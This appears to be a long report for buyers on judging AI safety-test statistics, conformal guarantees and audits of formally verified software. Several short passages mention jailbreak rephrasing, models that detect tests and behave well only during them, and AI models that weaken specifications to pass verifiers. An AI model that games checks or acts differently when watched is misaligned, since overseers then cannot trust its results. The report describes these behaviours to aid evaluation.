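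The usual remedy is to have people score a sample of the same outputs and correct the result for the scorer's errors, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) shows that a scorer can agree closely with human raters and still lead to many false findings, so a vendor's claim of close agreement is not enough. If failures are rare, a random sample of 500 answers may contain none, and it then can't be used to estimate how many the scorer misses. Planted failures like Ghafouri's avoid this problem.

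### What 520 clean prompts are worth

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) addresses AI safety tests most directly. Many developers use AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, and Kaur calculates how much a clean result on a set of that size should change anyone's mind. She compares the possibility that the model gives harmful answers at some worrying rate with the possibility that it does so at half that rate.

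If the worrying rate of harmful answers is 1%, a model at that rate would get through 520 prompts without a harmful answer only 0.5% of the time. A model with half that rate would do so about 7% of the time. A test with no harmful answers is therefore about 14 times as likely from the better model, which is substantial evidence. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, a model at that rate would give no harmful answers 59% of the time, and a model with half that rate 77% of the time. Someone who thought the two models equally likely before the test should then give the better one a probability of only about 56%.

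Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can shift such odds within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot double the odds in the model's favour if the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Many officials would want more than a doubling. A regulator who starts from even odds, and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, needs the odds to shift by a factor of 100. That takes about 900 clean prompts if the worrying rate is 1%, 9,200 if it is 0.1% and 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

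People often overreact to a single harmful answer. A model with a worrying rate of 1% would produce about five in 520 answers, so seeing only one still suggests that the model tested is the better of the two. But if testers can reproduce that answer, they have shown that the model is capable of it, which matters a great deal when one answer could help somebody make a weapon.

Vendors and testers often quote an attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw out a harmful answer. A buyer needs this rate for both unsafe and acceptable models, because a high rate alone does not show that a test is demanding. Suppose a team's method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but fails against the vendor's. If it succeeds against only 10% of acceptable models, its failure is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one, and one such campaign provides as much evidence as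 thousands of ordinary prompts. If it succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, perhaps because it counts mild rudeness as harm, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model. If it succeeds against 90% of both, its failure provides no information. To measure the rate for unsafe models, testers have to try their method on a model that they know to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the result.

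Her figures assume that the tests are roughly independent and that the scoring rule stays the same throughout. She took the harm rates from published estimates, which are scarce. The budget of 100,000 prompts is a judgement about what is practical, and a developer that could run ten million would lower the limit a hundredfold. Comparing the worrying rate with zero, instead of with half that rate, would also halve the limit. Even so, a few thousand prompts cannot support a claim of "one in a million".

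### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft engineers ran into this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, testers running one copy would wait an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

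Some engineers hoped to avoid lengthy testing by having three teams write separate versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A vendor who multiplies the miss rates of two AI safety filters also assumes independence. Two filters that each miss 1% of dangerous requests will together miss one in 10,000 only if their misses are unrelated. If both miss mostly requests in Welsh, for example, the combined rate could be close to 1%.

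According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer who knows nothing else about it should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing. Even odds on a billion hours would require a billion hours of running without failure. A claim of much higher reliability than the tests alone support is justified only if there were strong reasons to believe it before testing began.

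They examined the possible reasons and found each limited. A developer's good record helps only a little. By their formula, a developer whose ten past projects all succeeded still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short on the next. A proof can rule out particular faults, but it applies only to a description of the product and its surroundings. A simple design, small changes to a well-tried product and long use in similar conditions all add some confidence. Combining such evidence raises the level of reliability that anyone can justify, but not by the several orders of magnitude that some uses demand. Butler and Finelli likewise concluded that a choice between methods for extremely reliable software has to rest on "extrapolation or nonexperimental reasoning". Official estimates for the Space Shuttle and for nuclear reactors also rested on such reasoning.

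Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion is to design systems that don't depend on extremely reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which a plant's safety case could never assume that software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so operators also needed separate protection. A hospital could do the same by placing a simple program, proven to enforce a dose limit, between the AI tool and the patient, and keeping the pharmacist's check.

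Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their message in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but denied having set one numerical limit for all software. They pointed out that cheap computing makes very long simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and the scorer reliable. Likewise, a large AI developer can probably afford three million automated prompts, but it will have more trouble showing that they are three million different tests and that the scorer would have noticed a failure.

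### When 10,000 tests count for less

The rule of three assumes that each test is independent. But many AI test sets contain a few hundred basic requests, each worded many ways, and a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the rest. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of wordings per request and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 25 wordings per request and a ρ of 0.1, 10,000 prompts count as about 2,900 independent tests, and the bound rises from 3 to about 10 in 10,000. If all the wordings of each request gave the same result, the 10,000 prompts would count as only 400.

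Sometimes it isn't clear what the vendor counted. Kaur describes the model card, or technical summary, for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The card did not say how many of those responses were harmful, though responses are what users receive.

The tests must also resemble real use. If a system has no failures when tested on adult patients, that puts no limit on its failure rate in a children's ward unless there is reason to think the two groups are alike. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with about 9,000 real questions people had asked chatbots. By her measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. She adds that this shows only that the test prompts differ from ordinary use, and that they may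 be closer to what attackers write.

Attackers cause a further problem because they adapt. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a chatbot's safeguards. Ordinary users may never type it, and random testing will probably miss it. But an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and post it online, and the failure rate for everyone who copies it may be close to 100%. Testers therefore have to imitate attackers, for example by rephrasing a refused request in the past tense or as part of a role-play. Kaur warns that a hundred prompts from an expert, each adjusted to the last reply, count as one test. A vendor who counts them as a hundred tests will greatly overstate the evidence.

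Running more tests doesn't help if a model can detect tests and behaves well only during them, because the results mainly show how it behaves when tested. Buyers should check the developer's system card, the safety report that comes with a new model, for signs that the model could tell tests from real use. They can also ask for checks on a random sample of real sessions, which the model is less likely to treat as tests.

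A statistical guarantee applies only to the version that the vendor tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that only another long run without failures can restore confidence. Suppose a vendor finds two failures in 10,000 tests, fixes both and runs the same tests again without a failure. It cannot now claim a failure rate below 3 in 10,000, because its engineers have adjusted the tool to those tests. The vendor needs new tests. Customers of an online AI service cannot see which version is running, so they may not know that a guarantee has lapsed.

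Finally, somebody has to define a failure before seeing the results. Wan and colleagues had an AI judge rate answers for harm from 1 to 5. Counting every score of 3 or more as a failure gave a rate of 4.6%, but counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3% for the same answers. Two of their scorers also disagreed about which of the two models was easier to attack. A vendor who chooses the cut-off afterwards can pick the one that gives the lower failure rate. Wan and colleagues also found that 23 of 76 published papers on such testing gave no definition of harm, so a sales document may also lack one.

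### Testing until it passes

Suppose a tool fails once in every 1,000 uses, and the vendor wants to claim a lower rate. Under the rule of three, the vendor needs 3,000 tests without a failure, which this tool has about a 5% chance of achieving by luck. The buyer has reasonable protection if the vendor tries only once, but if the vendor keeps trying with fresh sets of 3,000, the chance of at least one set without a failure is 1 − 0.95ⁿ after n attempts, or about 40% after ten and 64% after twenty.

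The vendor could then truthfully report 3,000 tests without a failure. The twenty attempts together would contain 60,000 tests and about 60 failures, which would give a close estimate of the true failure rate. The buyer needs the results of all twenty attempts, which the published report may not include.

This can happen without dishonesty. An engineer may blame a bad result on a faulty test set and start again, or a team may try twenty settings of the same model and sell the best one. Dropping the one category of question that went badly has a similar effect, as does stopping as soon as the results look good. Retesting after a genuine repair is legitimate, but the vendor should use new tests and disclose the earlier attempts.

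### Conformal prediction and its average

Some vendors use a method called conformal prediction to attach a guarantee to each answer. The system gives a range or set of answers that will contain the right one with, say, 95% probability.

Suppose a tool predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. The vendor takes 99 past patients, calculates how far off each prediction was, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is 4 days, the tool adds "plus or minus 4 days" to every new prediction. If the next patient is like the earlier ones, the new error is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 95 of those places it is no larger than 4 days. The range therefore includes the actual length of stay at least 95% of the time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives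 the general proof, which holds however accurate or inaccurate the predictions are.

The guarantee holds only on average across all patients. For example, a 95% guarantee is met if the ranges are right for 99% of patients in a group that makes up 80% of the total, and for 79% of the remaining 20% (0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 79 = 95). Patients in the smaller group would then get a wrong range 21 times as often as those in the larger group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that nobody can give an exact guarantee of this kind for each individual without further assumptions about the data.

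A guarantee that holds overall may fail for the people who most need a reliable answer. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, examined forecasts that gave ranges for the course of Alzheimer's disease. The ranges met their overall target, but in 57 of 68 comparisons they fell short for the patient group at highest risk. In one set of patients, ranges meant to contain the true outcome 90% of the time did so for only about 83% of those with severe symptoms. Calibrating each group separately can help, but it requires enough patients. With n patients in a group, the guarantee for a usable range can be at most n/(n + 1), so a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 patients.

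Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found the same problem in pictures of skin conditions, where the guarantee held overall but not for melanoma, a dangerous cancer. In a separate test on tissue slides, the guarantee held for the clinics that had supplied the original data but failed at two others until the researchers recalibrated the system with 1,000 images from the new clinics. They also warn that the guarantee can be useless when there are only two possible answers. A tool that answers "benign or malignant" is always right, so it could give that answer to 90% of patients, be wrong about all the others and still meet a 90% guarantee.

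Newer methods reduce these differences. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) describes one that can extend the guarantee to chosen groups. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) comes with free software for measuring how far a guarantee holds beyond the average. So a buyer can reasonably ask for the results for each important group and the typical size of the ranges.

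### Asking for the numbers

The buyer should first ask for raw counts: how many tests, how many answers per test and how many failures. The buyer can apply the rule of three to "no failures in 10,000" but not to "99.99% safe". Developers already have these counts, yet Kaur found only one result with both exact numbers in nine public reports on leading AI models.

The sampling plan should explain where the test cases came from, who selected them and how many are variants of one another. It should also give the number of cases for each group of users that matters to the buyer. If the vendor wrote all the cases, the buyer should find out whether the engineers who built the system had seen them.

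The vendor's definition of a failure should be dated before the first test. It should come with the name of the scorer, the scorer's cut-off, and the share of planted failures the scorer caught. A vendor that hasn't measured this share can't know the upper bound on its system's failure rate.

A list of all runs should include the abandoned ones, with the version tested and the reason for stopping. The contract can require the vendor to confirm in writing that the list is complete. Completeness is the only item here that a buyer can't check from the results, so a false statement about it should have consequences.

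It is also worth paying an independent reviewer to run a test that the vendor has never seen. A hospital might supply 300 records from its own wards. If the tool makes no mistakes on them, its failure rate there is probably below 1%, which falls far short of confirming a claim of one in a million. But a single mistake could refute that claim, because if it were true, the chance of any mistakes in 300 records would be about 0.03%.

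## What was found when published proofs were checked again

In recent years researchers, customers and competitors have re-examined the proofs for several products whose makers described them as formally verified. Most of the proofs covered less than the makers had claimed, but errors in code that had a finished proof were much rarer.

### Sixty-two instructions and fifty-one proofs

Succinct Labs' SP1 Hypercube runs a program and issues a short cryptographic receipt showing that it did so correctly. Other computers can check the receipt without repeating the work. Ethereum blockchain developers take a close interest in such systems because a flaw could let an attacker obtain a receipt for a false result or stop the system from issuing receipts. SP1 imitates a processor that follows the open RISC-V standard, so its makers have to show that it carries out each kind of instruction as the standard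 requires.

In October 2025 Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean to verify "the correctness of the entire core" of SP1, and listed 62 instructions. Gunton reviewed the work for the Ethereum Foundation in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (2026) and found complete, correct proofs for 51 of them. The other 11 fell short in four ways.

| Problem | Instructions | What a buyer could have requested |
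|---|---|---|
| Nobody had stated a theorem. | 3 | A list that matches each instruction to its theorem |
| The proof depended on unfinished steps. | 6 | Lean's list of axioms for each theorem |
| Two assumptions contradicted each other, which made the proof vacuous. | 1 | One realistic example that meets all the assumptions |
| An assumption excluded valid inputs. | 1 | The assumptions in plain English, or the results of a standard test suite |

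The first two requests would have exposed nine of the 11 without anyone having to follow a proof.

The instruction with the excluded inputs is a jump, which makes the processor continue at an address it calculates by adding two numbers. The RISC-V standard requires the processor to round an odd sum down to the next even number, so 1,001 becomes 1,000. SP1's designers left out this rounding, and SP1 crashed when the sum was odd. The theorem about this instruction assumed that the sum was a multiple of 4, so it didn't cover odd sums and was true despite the mistake.

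Gunton thinks the practical effect may have been small, because compilers almost never produce such sums, though an attacker might use one to halt the system. The jump problem was outside the scope of the verification team's work, because they had tried only to rule out receipts for false results, and the mistake could not lead to one. But the announcement promised "correctness", and most readers would expect a correct processor to keep running.

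Ordinary testing revealed the mistake. The RISC-V community maintains a standard set of tests, and SP1 passed 62 of the 64 that Gunton reports. It failed the jump test and a test of an instruction that Succinct had never implemented. Where a public test suite exists, a buyer can ask for the results alongside the proof.

Alex Hicks then used an AI agent to help review the remaining theorems. Hicks gave it the jump mistake as an example and asked it to list each theorem's goal and assumptions and judge whether they were reasonable under the RISC-V standard. This exposed the vacuous theorem, which concerned an instruction that compares two numbers. Someone had copied an assumption from the proof for a similar instruction, so the theorem's assumptions required the same table entry to be both 0 and 1. The corrected theorem is easy to prove, and the instruction had always worked properly.

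The agent's search also showed that four instructions for loading two or four bytes from memory had the wrong specification. Their theorems compared them with the rule for loading a single byte, so even a finished proof would not have shown that the instructions were correct.

Succinct had hired Nethermind to verify the 41 arithmetic instructions and had taken on the other 21 itself. In the end, 40 of Nethermind's 41 instructions had good proofs, compared with 11 of Succinct's 21. The difference is a good reason to ask who proved which part, but it does not show that outsiders do better work, because Succinct's share included jumps and memory access, which may be harder to verify than arithmetic.

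Gunton credits Succinct with listing several assumptions in its announcement, including that memory behaves consistently from one step to the next. Each theorem covers a single instruction, and nobody had proved that the steps together run a whole program correctly. He still found "significant misleading statements" in the announcement, which he attributes partly to simplification for a general audience and partly to real errors in the proofs. Succinct fixed the jump in its next release.

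He recommends that verification teams prove a few theorems about the whole system instead of dozens about its parts. They should also record which versions of the software they used (the SP1 proofs listed the version of Lean but not of SP1) and rebuild the proofs whenever the relevant code changes. Before announcing anything, they should test the claims and have both an AI system and someone who has not worked on the project review them. A buyer could require any of these steps in a contract.

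### A dispute over verified cryptography

Signal's developers use encryption code from Cryspen, a company co-founded by the verification researcher Karthikeyan Bhargavan. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen flaws in two Cryspen libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. (The current version of the paper calls the company CE Labs.) Nine were in unverified code. One of these mixed up the order of bytes on some machines, so Signal's software failed to decrypt messages. Another reset a counter whose values must never repeat to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which could let an eavesdropper forge messages or, with one common cipher, read them.

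Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's company, argued that affected users do not care whether a fault is in an internal component or in the library itself. It also complained that Cryspen had never announced the byte-order bug, and that the only notice was in a database most developers never look at. A buyer of any verified product should know how the vendor will report flaws, including those in parts without a proof.

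The other four flaws were in the specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* describes three of them, all in the work on ML-KEM, an American standard for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The first is in a formula for restoring a compressed number. Zero should come back as zero, but in one setting the specification gives 832 because it reuses a rounding constant from the formula above it. The second is in a formula that adds numbers in two incompatible forms, like adding metres to feet.

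In both cases the program did the right calculation but the specification was wrong, so any attempt to prove that the two matched should have failed. Nobody noticed the mismatch because Cryspen's build settings made the proof tool accept the file linking the program to the specification without checking it.

The third flaw is a proof step asserting that certain numbers are always 0 or 1, though they can be as high as 4,095. The tool should have rejected this step, but by default it skipped the files that take longest to check, and Symbolic Software found no automated run in which anyone had changed that setting. In Cryspen's public table of verified modules, the file containing this step had a "yes" in all three columns, including correctness, but a comment at the top of the file gave a lower status.

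An official who cannot judge the mathematics can still ask how such a table was made. If someone entered each "yes" by hand, the official should ask for the dated log of a complete run and a list of everything the run skipped.

Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, gave Cryspen's account a week after the first criticism. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He described libcrux as a young library, still in pre-release, with proofs for only some of its parts, and said the company had begun to revise its documentation. He also reported on HACL*, an older library he helped to build, which Firefox and Linux use. It has 245,000 lines of verified source code and about 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years the project twice found errors in its specifications. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code, for instance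 on machines the developers had not tested.

The same day, Symbolic Software published the three flaws it had found. They do not quite refute Bhargavan, because none of them made the program calculate wrongly. But customers of a verified library pay for the assurance that someone has checked the program against the right standard, and nobody had done that for these files. Bhargavan also wrote that Cryspen accepts a proposed change only after all the code passes verification. If Symbolic Software describes the build settings correctly, that cannot have been true of the skipped files.

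flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that takes Kobeissi's side, puts the share of the ML-KEM code with checked proofs at 58.4%. It also quotes Bhargavan's admission to The Register about the public warnings: "we did not do great with these advisories." According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen had blocked its account and rejected its proposed fixes as an act of bad faith, then adopted them four days later under its chief executive's name.

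Kobeissi has a commercial interest in the dispute. His company, Symbolic Software, sells its services to software makers, and its post about the bugs ends with an invitation to hire it. In May 2026 it also released hpke-ng, a competitor to hpke-rs that it advertises as faster and smaller. This may have influenced his choice of target and the severity he gave each flaw. It does not affect the flaws themselves, since anyone can put zero into the formula and get 832. A buyer who reads one vendor's attack on another should look for findings that a third party can repeat, and give less weight to how the attacker describes them.

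He also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same kinds of gap in both. The projects differed in how systematically they documented the limits of their proofs, whether they reran the proofs automatically and how clearly they told users what the proofs covered. A buyer can compare suppliers on all three points without any mathematics.

Kobeissi's later paper, *Verification Facade* (2026), examines the tool that translates libcrux's code into a form suitable for proof. It describes five deliberately insecure programs that passed their tests and went through the tool without a warning.

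### How the proved parts held up

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong data. The researchers found them by reading the code, comparing the systems with one another and sending them faulty network messages. Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connected the proved part to networks and disks, two were in specifications or their tests, and three were in the verification tools. Two of the tool bugs could make a tool approve an incorrect program.

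Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months studying three verified systems. They looked specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree with one another, and found none. Four widely used unverified systems had 12 such errors among the bugs reported in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems had far more features and users, and three verified systems are a small sample.

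One mistake in the code of ordinary software is enough to cause a failure. Verified parts of software hold up well because a mistake in their code survives only if the specification or the tool contains a second mistake that happens to hide it. In libcrux, for example, the specifications were wrong in places where the code was correct, and a complete run of the proofs should have revealed the mismatch.

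A more recent test had a similar outcome. In 2026 ten AI agents built lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes an attempt to break the program. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI system testing it would not learn of the proofs and give up early. The AI system ran the program about 105 million times on unusual inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code.

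It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the code that reads ZIP file headers, which nobody had written any theorems about. That code would accept a 156-byte file labelled as containing several exabytes, and then run out of memory. The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. A program that requested an extremely large block of memory could receive a tiny one and then write past the end of it. This affected every version of Lean 4 released by then.

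The theorem about compressing and restoring data was true throughout, but it covers only files that the program compressed itself. An attacker would send a file made some other way. A buyer can ask whether a vendor's theorem also covers input from someone who wants to cause harm.

Occasionally the proof checker is at fault. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) describes how, in July 2026, Lean's own checker accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. An older version of an independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a report. A second checker is still worth using, since the false proof passed both only because each had its own bug, but a reviewer should run the latest version of both.

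In *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025) re-examined a machine-checked implementation of a zero-knowledge protocol, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The developers had described the code as high-assurance, but the researchers found errors in the two properties that matter most to a user. The proof that nobody could pass off a false statement was incorrect, and they showed how an attacker could do it. The mathematical definition of secrecy was also inadequate, so the party being convinced could recover the secret.

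### When AI writes the specification

AI systems increasingly write specifications as well as programs and proofs. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how much verification establishes in such cases. They repeated a published method in which an AI model writes a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and then translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of 164 short programming exercises.

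The verifier accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 attempts. Vempaty and colleagues found that 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no guarantee about the result, such as "the output is the largest number in the list". For those programs, the verifier had confirmed only basic points, such as that the program eventually stops. Another 3.4% contained a guarantee that did not refer to anything defined in the separate specification, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a named part of the specification. On two harder sets of exercises, that last share was 2.7% and 2.3%.

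The researchers caution that this does not prove that the other 98% are meaningless. A promise can be useful without naming anything in the specification, and one that does name something can still be trivial. The published method also gave the model an example with no promise in it, which the model may have imitated. About 93% of the 1,640 attempts passed the exercises' basic tests, so most of the programs were probably fine, but the evidence for that came from the tests, and the "verified" label added little to it.

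Requiring the link to a named specification helps only up to a point. Vempaty and colleagues built a system that rejects any program without that link and tested it on two sets of Rust exercises. Of the programs in which every part had a proof, 11.5% in one set and 14.8% in the other still failed hidden tests. Possible reasons include weak specifications and errors in translation or in the tests. For the second set, they also checked whether the specifications were strong enough to reject wrong answers. Of the programs that were fully proved and passed the tests, only 41% passed this and the other checks in the series.

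*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on real software, which is harder than exercises, by asking it to repair code for 500 problems reported in open-source projects. When the model wrote its own specifications, only 56% passed an audit. Most of the rest covered only part of the required behaviour. With a correct specification from the researchers, the model solved 95% of the problems, compared with 85% without one. About a quarter of the repairs that passed every hidden test still failed on some other input. A proof against a good specification can catch such errors, so the remedy for weak specifications is to improve them and keep the proofs.

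A model may also learn to make the verifier's task easier by changing the specification or assuming what it is supposed to prove. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their models with an automatic audit that rejects such proofs.

A vendor's acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of quality. A buyer should ask how many of the specifications someone has checked against the original requirements, and how many of those failed.

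### Translating a specification back into English

Most buyers cannot make that comparison themselves, because the specification is in a formal language. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that could help. One AI model translates the formal specification into plain English without seeing the requirement it is supposed to express. A second model then compares the translation with the requirement and reports any difference.

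In one example, the requirement is to remove the first element of a list. The specification's English translation reads "all elements except the last one", and the second model flags that the program would remove the last element instead. A verifier would accept such a program, but anyone who reads the two English sentences can see the mistake.

The first model is not shown the requirement because a reader who knows what a specification should mean tends to see that meaning in it. When the researchers let the first model see the requirement, the share of faulty specifications the tool detected fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. Even showing the second model the formal text made the results slightly worse.

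The test used 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. Some pairs matched and others contained a planted error. About a third of the specifications had been rewritten without changing their meaning, so that detecting an edit was not enough to score well. The main score averaged the share of matching pairs the tool accepted and the share of faulty pairs it flagged. The tool scored from 88% in Lean and Rocq to 93% in Dafny. A single model given both texts at once scored between 80% and 84%, or between 83% and 89% with a checklist.

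The remaining errors matter if a buyer wants to use the tool to clear a product. In Lean it missed about one faulty specification in nine, and in the worst of the four languages it wrongly flagged more than one good specification in five. Suppose a product has 200 specifications, ten of them wrong, and the tool is as accurate as it was in Dafny. It would probably flag nine or ten of the wrong ones, along with about 16 of the 190 good ones. If its errors are independent, there is still a 43% chance that it misses at least one wrong specification. The flagged specifications would give the buyer useful questions for the vendor, but a check that flagged nothing would not show that all the specifications are right.

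The test was also easier than real work. Each specification was short enough to read at a glance, unlike those behind the Signal proofs by Chaudhuri and colleagues, and in two of the languages most of the planted errors simply reversed the meaning of the statement. The benefit of the two-step method shrank with better models and almost disappeared with the strongest one tried as the judge. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, on statements written by an AI system and labelled by people, in which the two-step method scored 0.65, against 0.85 for showing one model both texts.

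Officials have another reason to prefer two steps, whichever method scores higher. They have to trust a single model's verdict, but the blind translation is in English, so the hospital's own staff can read it and do the second model's job themselves.

For the dosing tool, an AI model that the vendor did not choose could translate the specification into plain English for the independent reviewer. The reviewer should first remove comments and descriptive names from the specification, because these often state what the author intended. In libcrux, the code with the wrong formal specification had a correct English comment.

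Suppose the hospital required "no more than 4 grams in any 24 hours" and the translation reads "no more than 4 grams per calendar day." A pharmacist would see that the translated rule allows a patient to receive 4 grams at 11 p.m. and another 4 grams at 1 a.m. This could happen even if the vendor had a flawless proof that the system follows the translated rule.

Errors like these are fairly common even in respected work. One example is the 2025 benchmark that Ammann cites as evidence of AI's progress in writing verified code. Amster and colleagues report that its creators checked specifications by hand and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were badly translated from the original task.

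### How representative these projects are

The published cases probably exaggerate how often verified software has problems, so SP1 doesn't show that about a fifth of all verified components lack a proper proof. Reviewers did not pick these projects at random. Hicks audited SP1 after the jump mistake was discovered, and Kobeissi published his first findings on libcrux after another bug in it had become public. An audit that finds embarrassing problems is also more likely to become a paper than one that finds nothing.

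But the audits may also understate how often proofs fail. Outsiders could examine these projects only because their developers had published the code and the proofs, and most of those developers were specialists. A vendor that keeps its proofs secret has less reason to fear correction and may have taken less care. The reviewers may also have missed some flaws. Nobody knows how these effects balance out, so the audits cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for the industry.

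These cases are better evidence about where to look. Different people working on quite different software repeatedly found problems in unverified connecting code, in specifications and in proofs that nobody had run to the end. Reviewers with a fixed budget will usually find more by checking those than by rereading the finished proofs. The zero-knowledge protocol shows why some of the budget should still go to checking the central theorem, especially if few people outside the project have studied it.

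Anthropic reports that language models have made verification practical for many more projects, which makes outside review more important. The review of SP1 appeared seven months after the announcement, so a customer who relied on the announcement before then would have had no warning. A buyer can ask whether anyone outside the company has re-examined the proofs, what they found and what the vendor then changed. A vendor that can show a few corrected errors in its specifications, as the HACL* developers can, may well deserve more trust than one that reports none, because the second vendor may never have let anyone check.

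## Experiments on how laypeople judge technical claims

A buyer who followed the dispute over Cryspen's encryption libraries heard two specialists, Kobeissi and Bhargavan, give conflicting accounts of the same code. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between such rivals without becoming an expert. Goldman finds the same problem in Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

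Goldman lists five sources of evidence a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), Neil Levy replies that using any of them well takes the expertise the layperson lacks.

### Goldman's five sources in a buyer's hands

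Laypeople can't check most of what an expert says in an argument, but they can notice who answers objections. Goldman counts it as a sign, though not proof, that one expert knows more if that expert rebuts every point while the other leaves several unanswered. He warns that coached witnesses can also seem well informed. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a real expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. A buyer can reduce this advantage by having both sides exchange objections and answers in writing, where a quick, confident manner counts for less.

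Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they rely on one another. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of sound proofs and 30% of unsound ones. One approval then triples the odds that a proof is sound. A second approval from an equally good, independent reviewer triples them again, to nine times the original. If the second reviewer approves whatever the first approved, the odds stay at three times the original. Goldman shows that a second opinion also adds nothing if the second reviewer follows the first only sometimes, but is equally likely to do so whether the first is right or wrong.

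Levy objects that outsiders can't tell how independent experts are, because scientists constantly rely on one another's work, and rightly so. This matters less to a buyer, who can hire two reviewers and keep each from seeing the other's report until both have finished. The reviewers may still miss the same problems, much as separately written programs failed on the same inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

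Appraisals by third parties include degrees, professional accreditation and references. Levy notes that the layperson must then decide which appraisers to trust, and that both sides in a lasting dispute usually include people with excellent credentials. Credentials can still help a buyer rule out a reviewer from the wrong field. For example, an expert in proof checkers may be a poor judge of whether a hospital's records are complete.

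Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Levy replies that each side in a dispute can accuse the other of bias, and in the Cryspen case both men had something to sell. A buyer can avoid part of the problem by choosing the reviewer and paying a fixed fee whatever the verdict, but this doesn't remove a bias shared by a whole field. Goldman notes that researchers competing for money may exaggerate their evidence to outsiders, and specialists in formal verification benefit when buyers value proofs highly.

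Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence about an expert. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. Levy replies that if a mechanic fits new brake pads and they work well, this shows that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. In AI safety, a rare failure may also take years to appear. Buyers can test a reviewer more quickly by supplying a proof with a known fault, such as the contradictory assumptions in SP1, and seeing whether the reviewer finds it.

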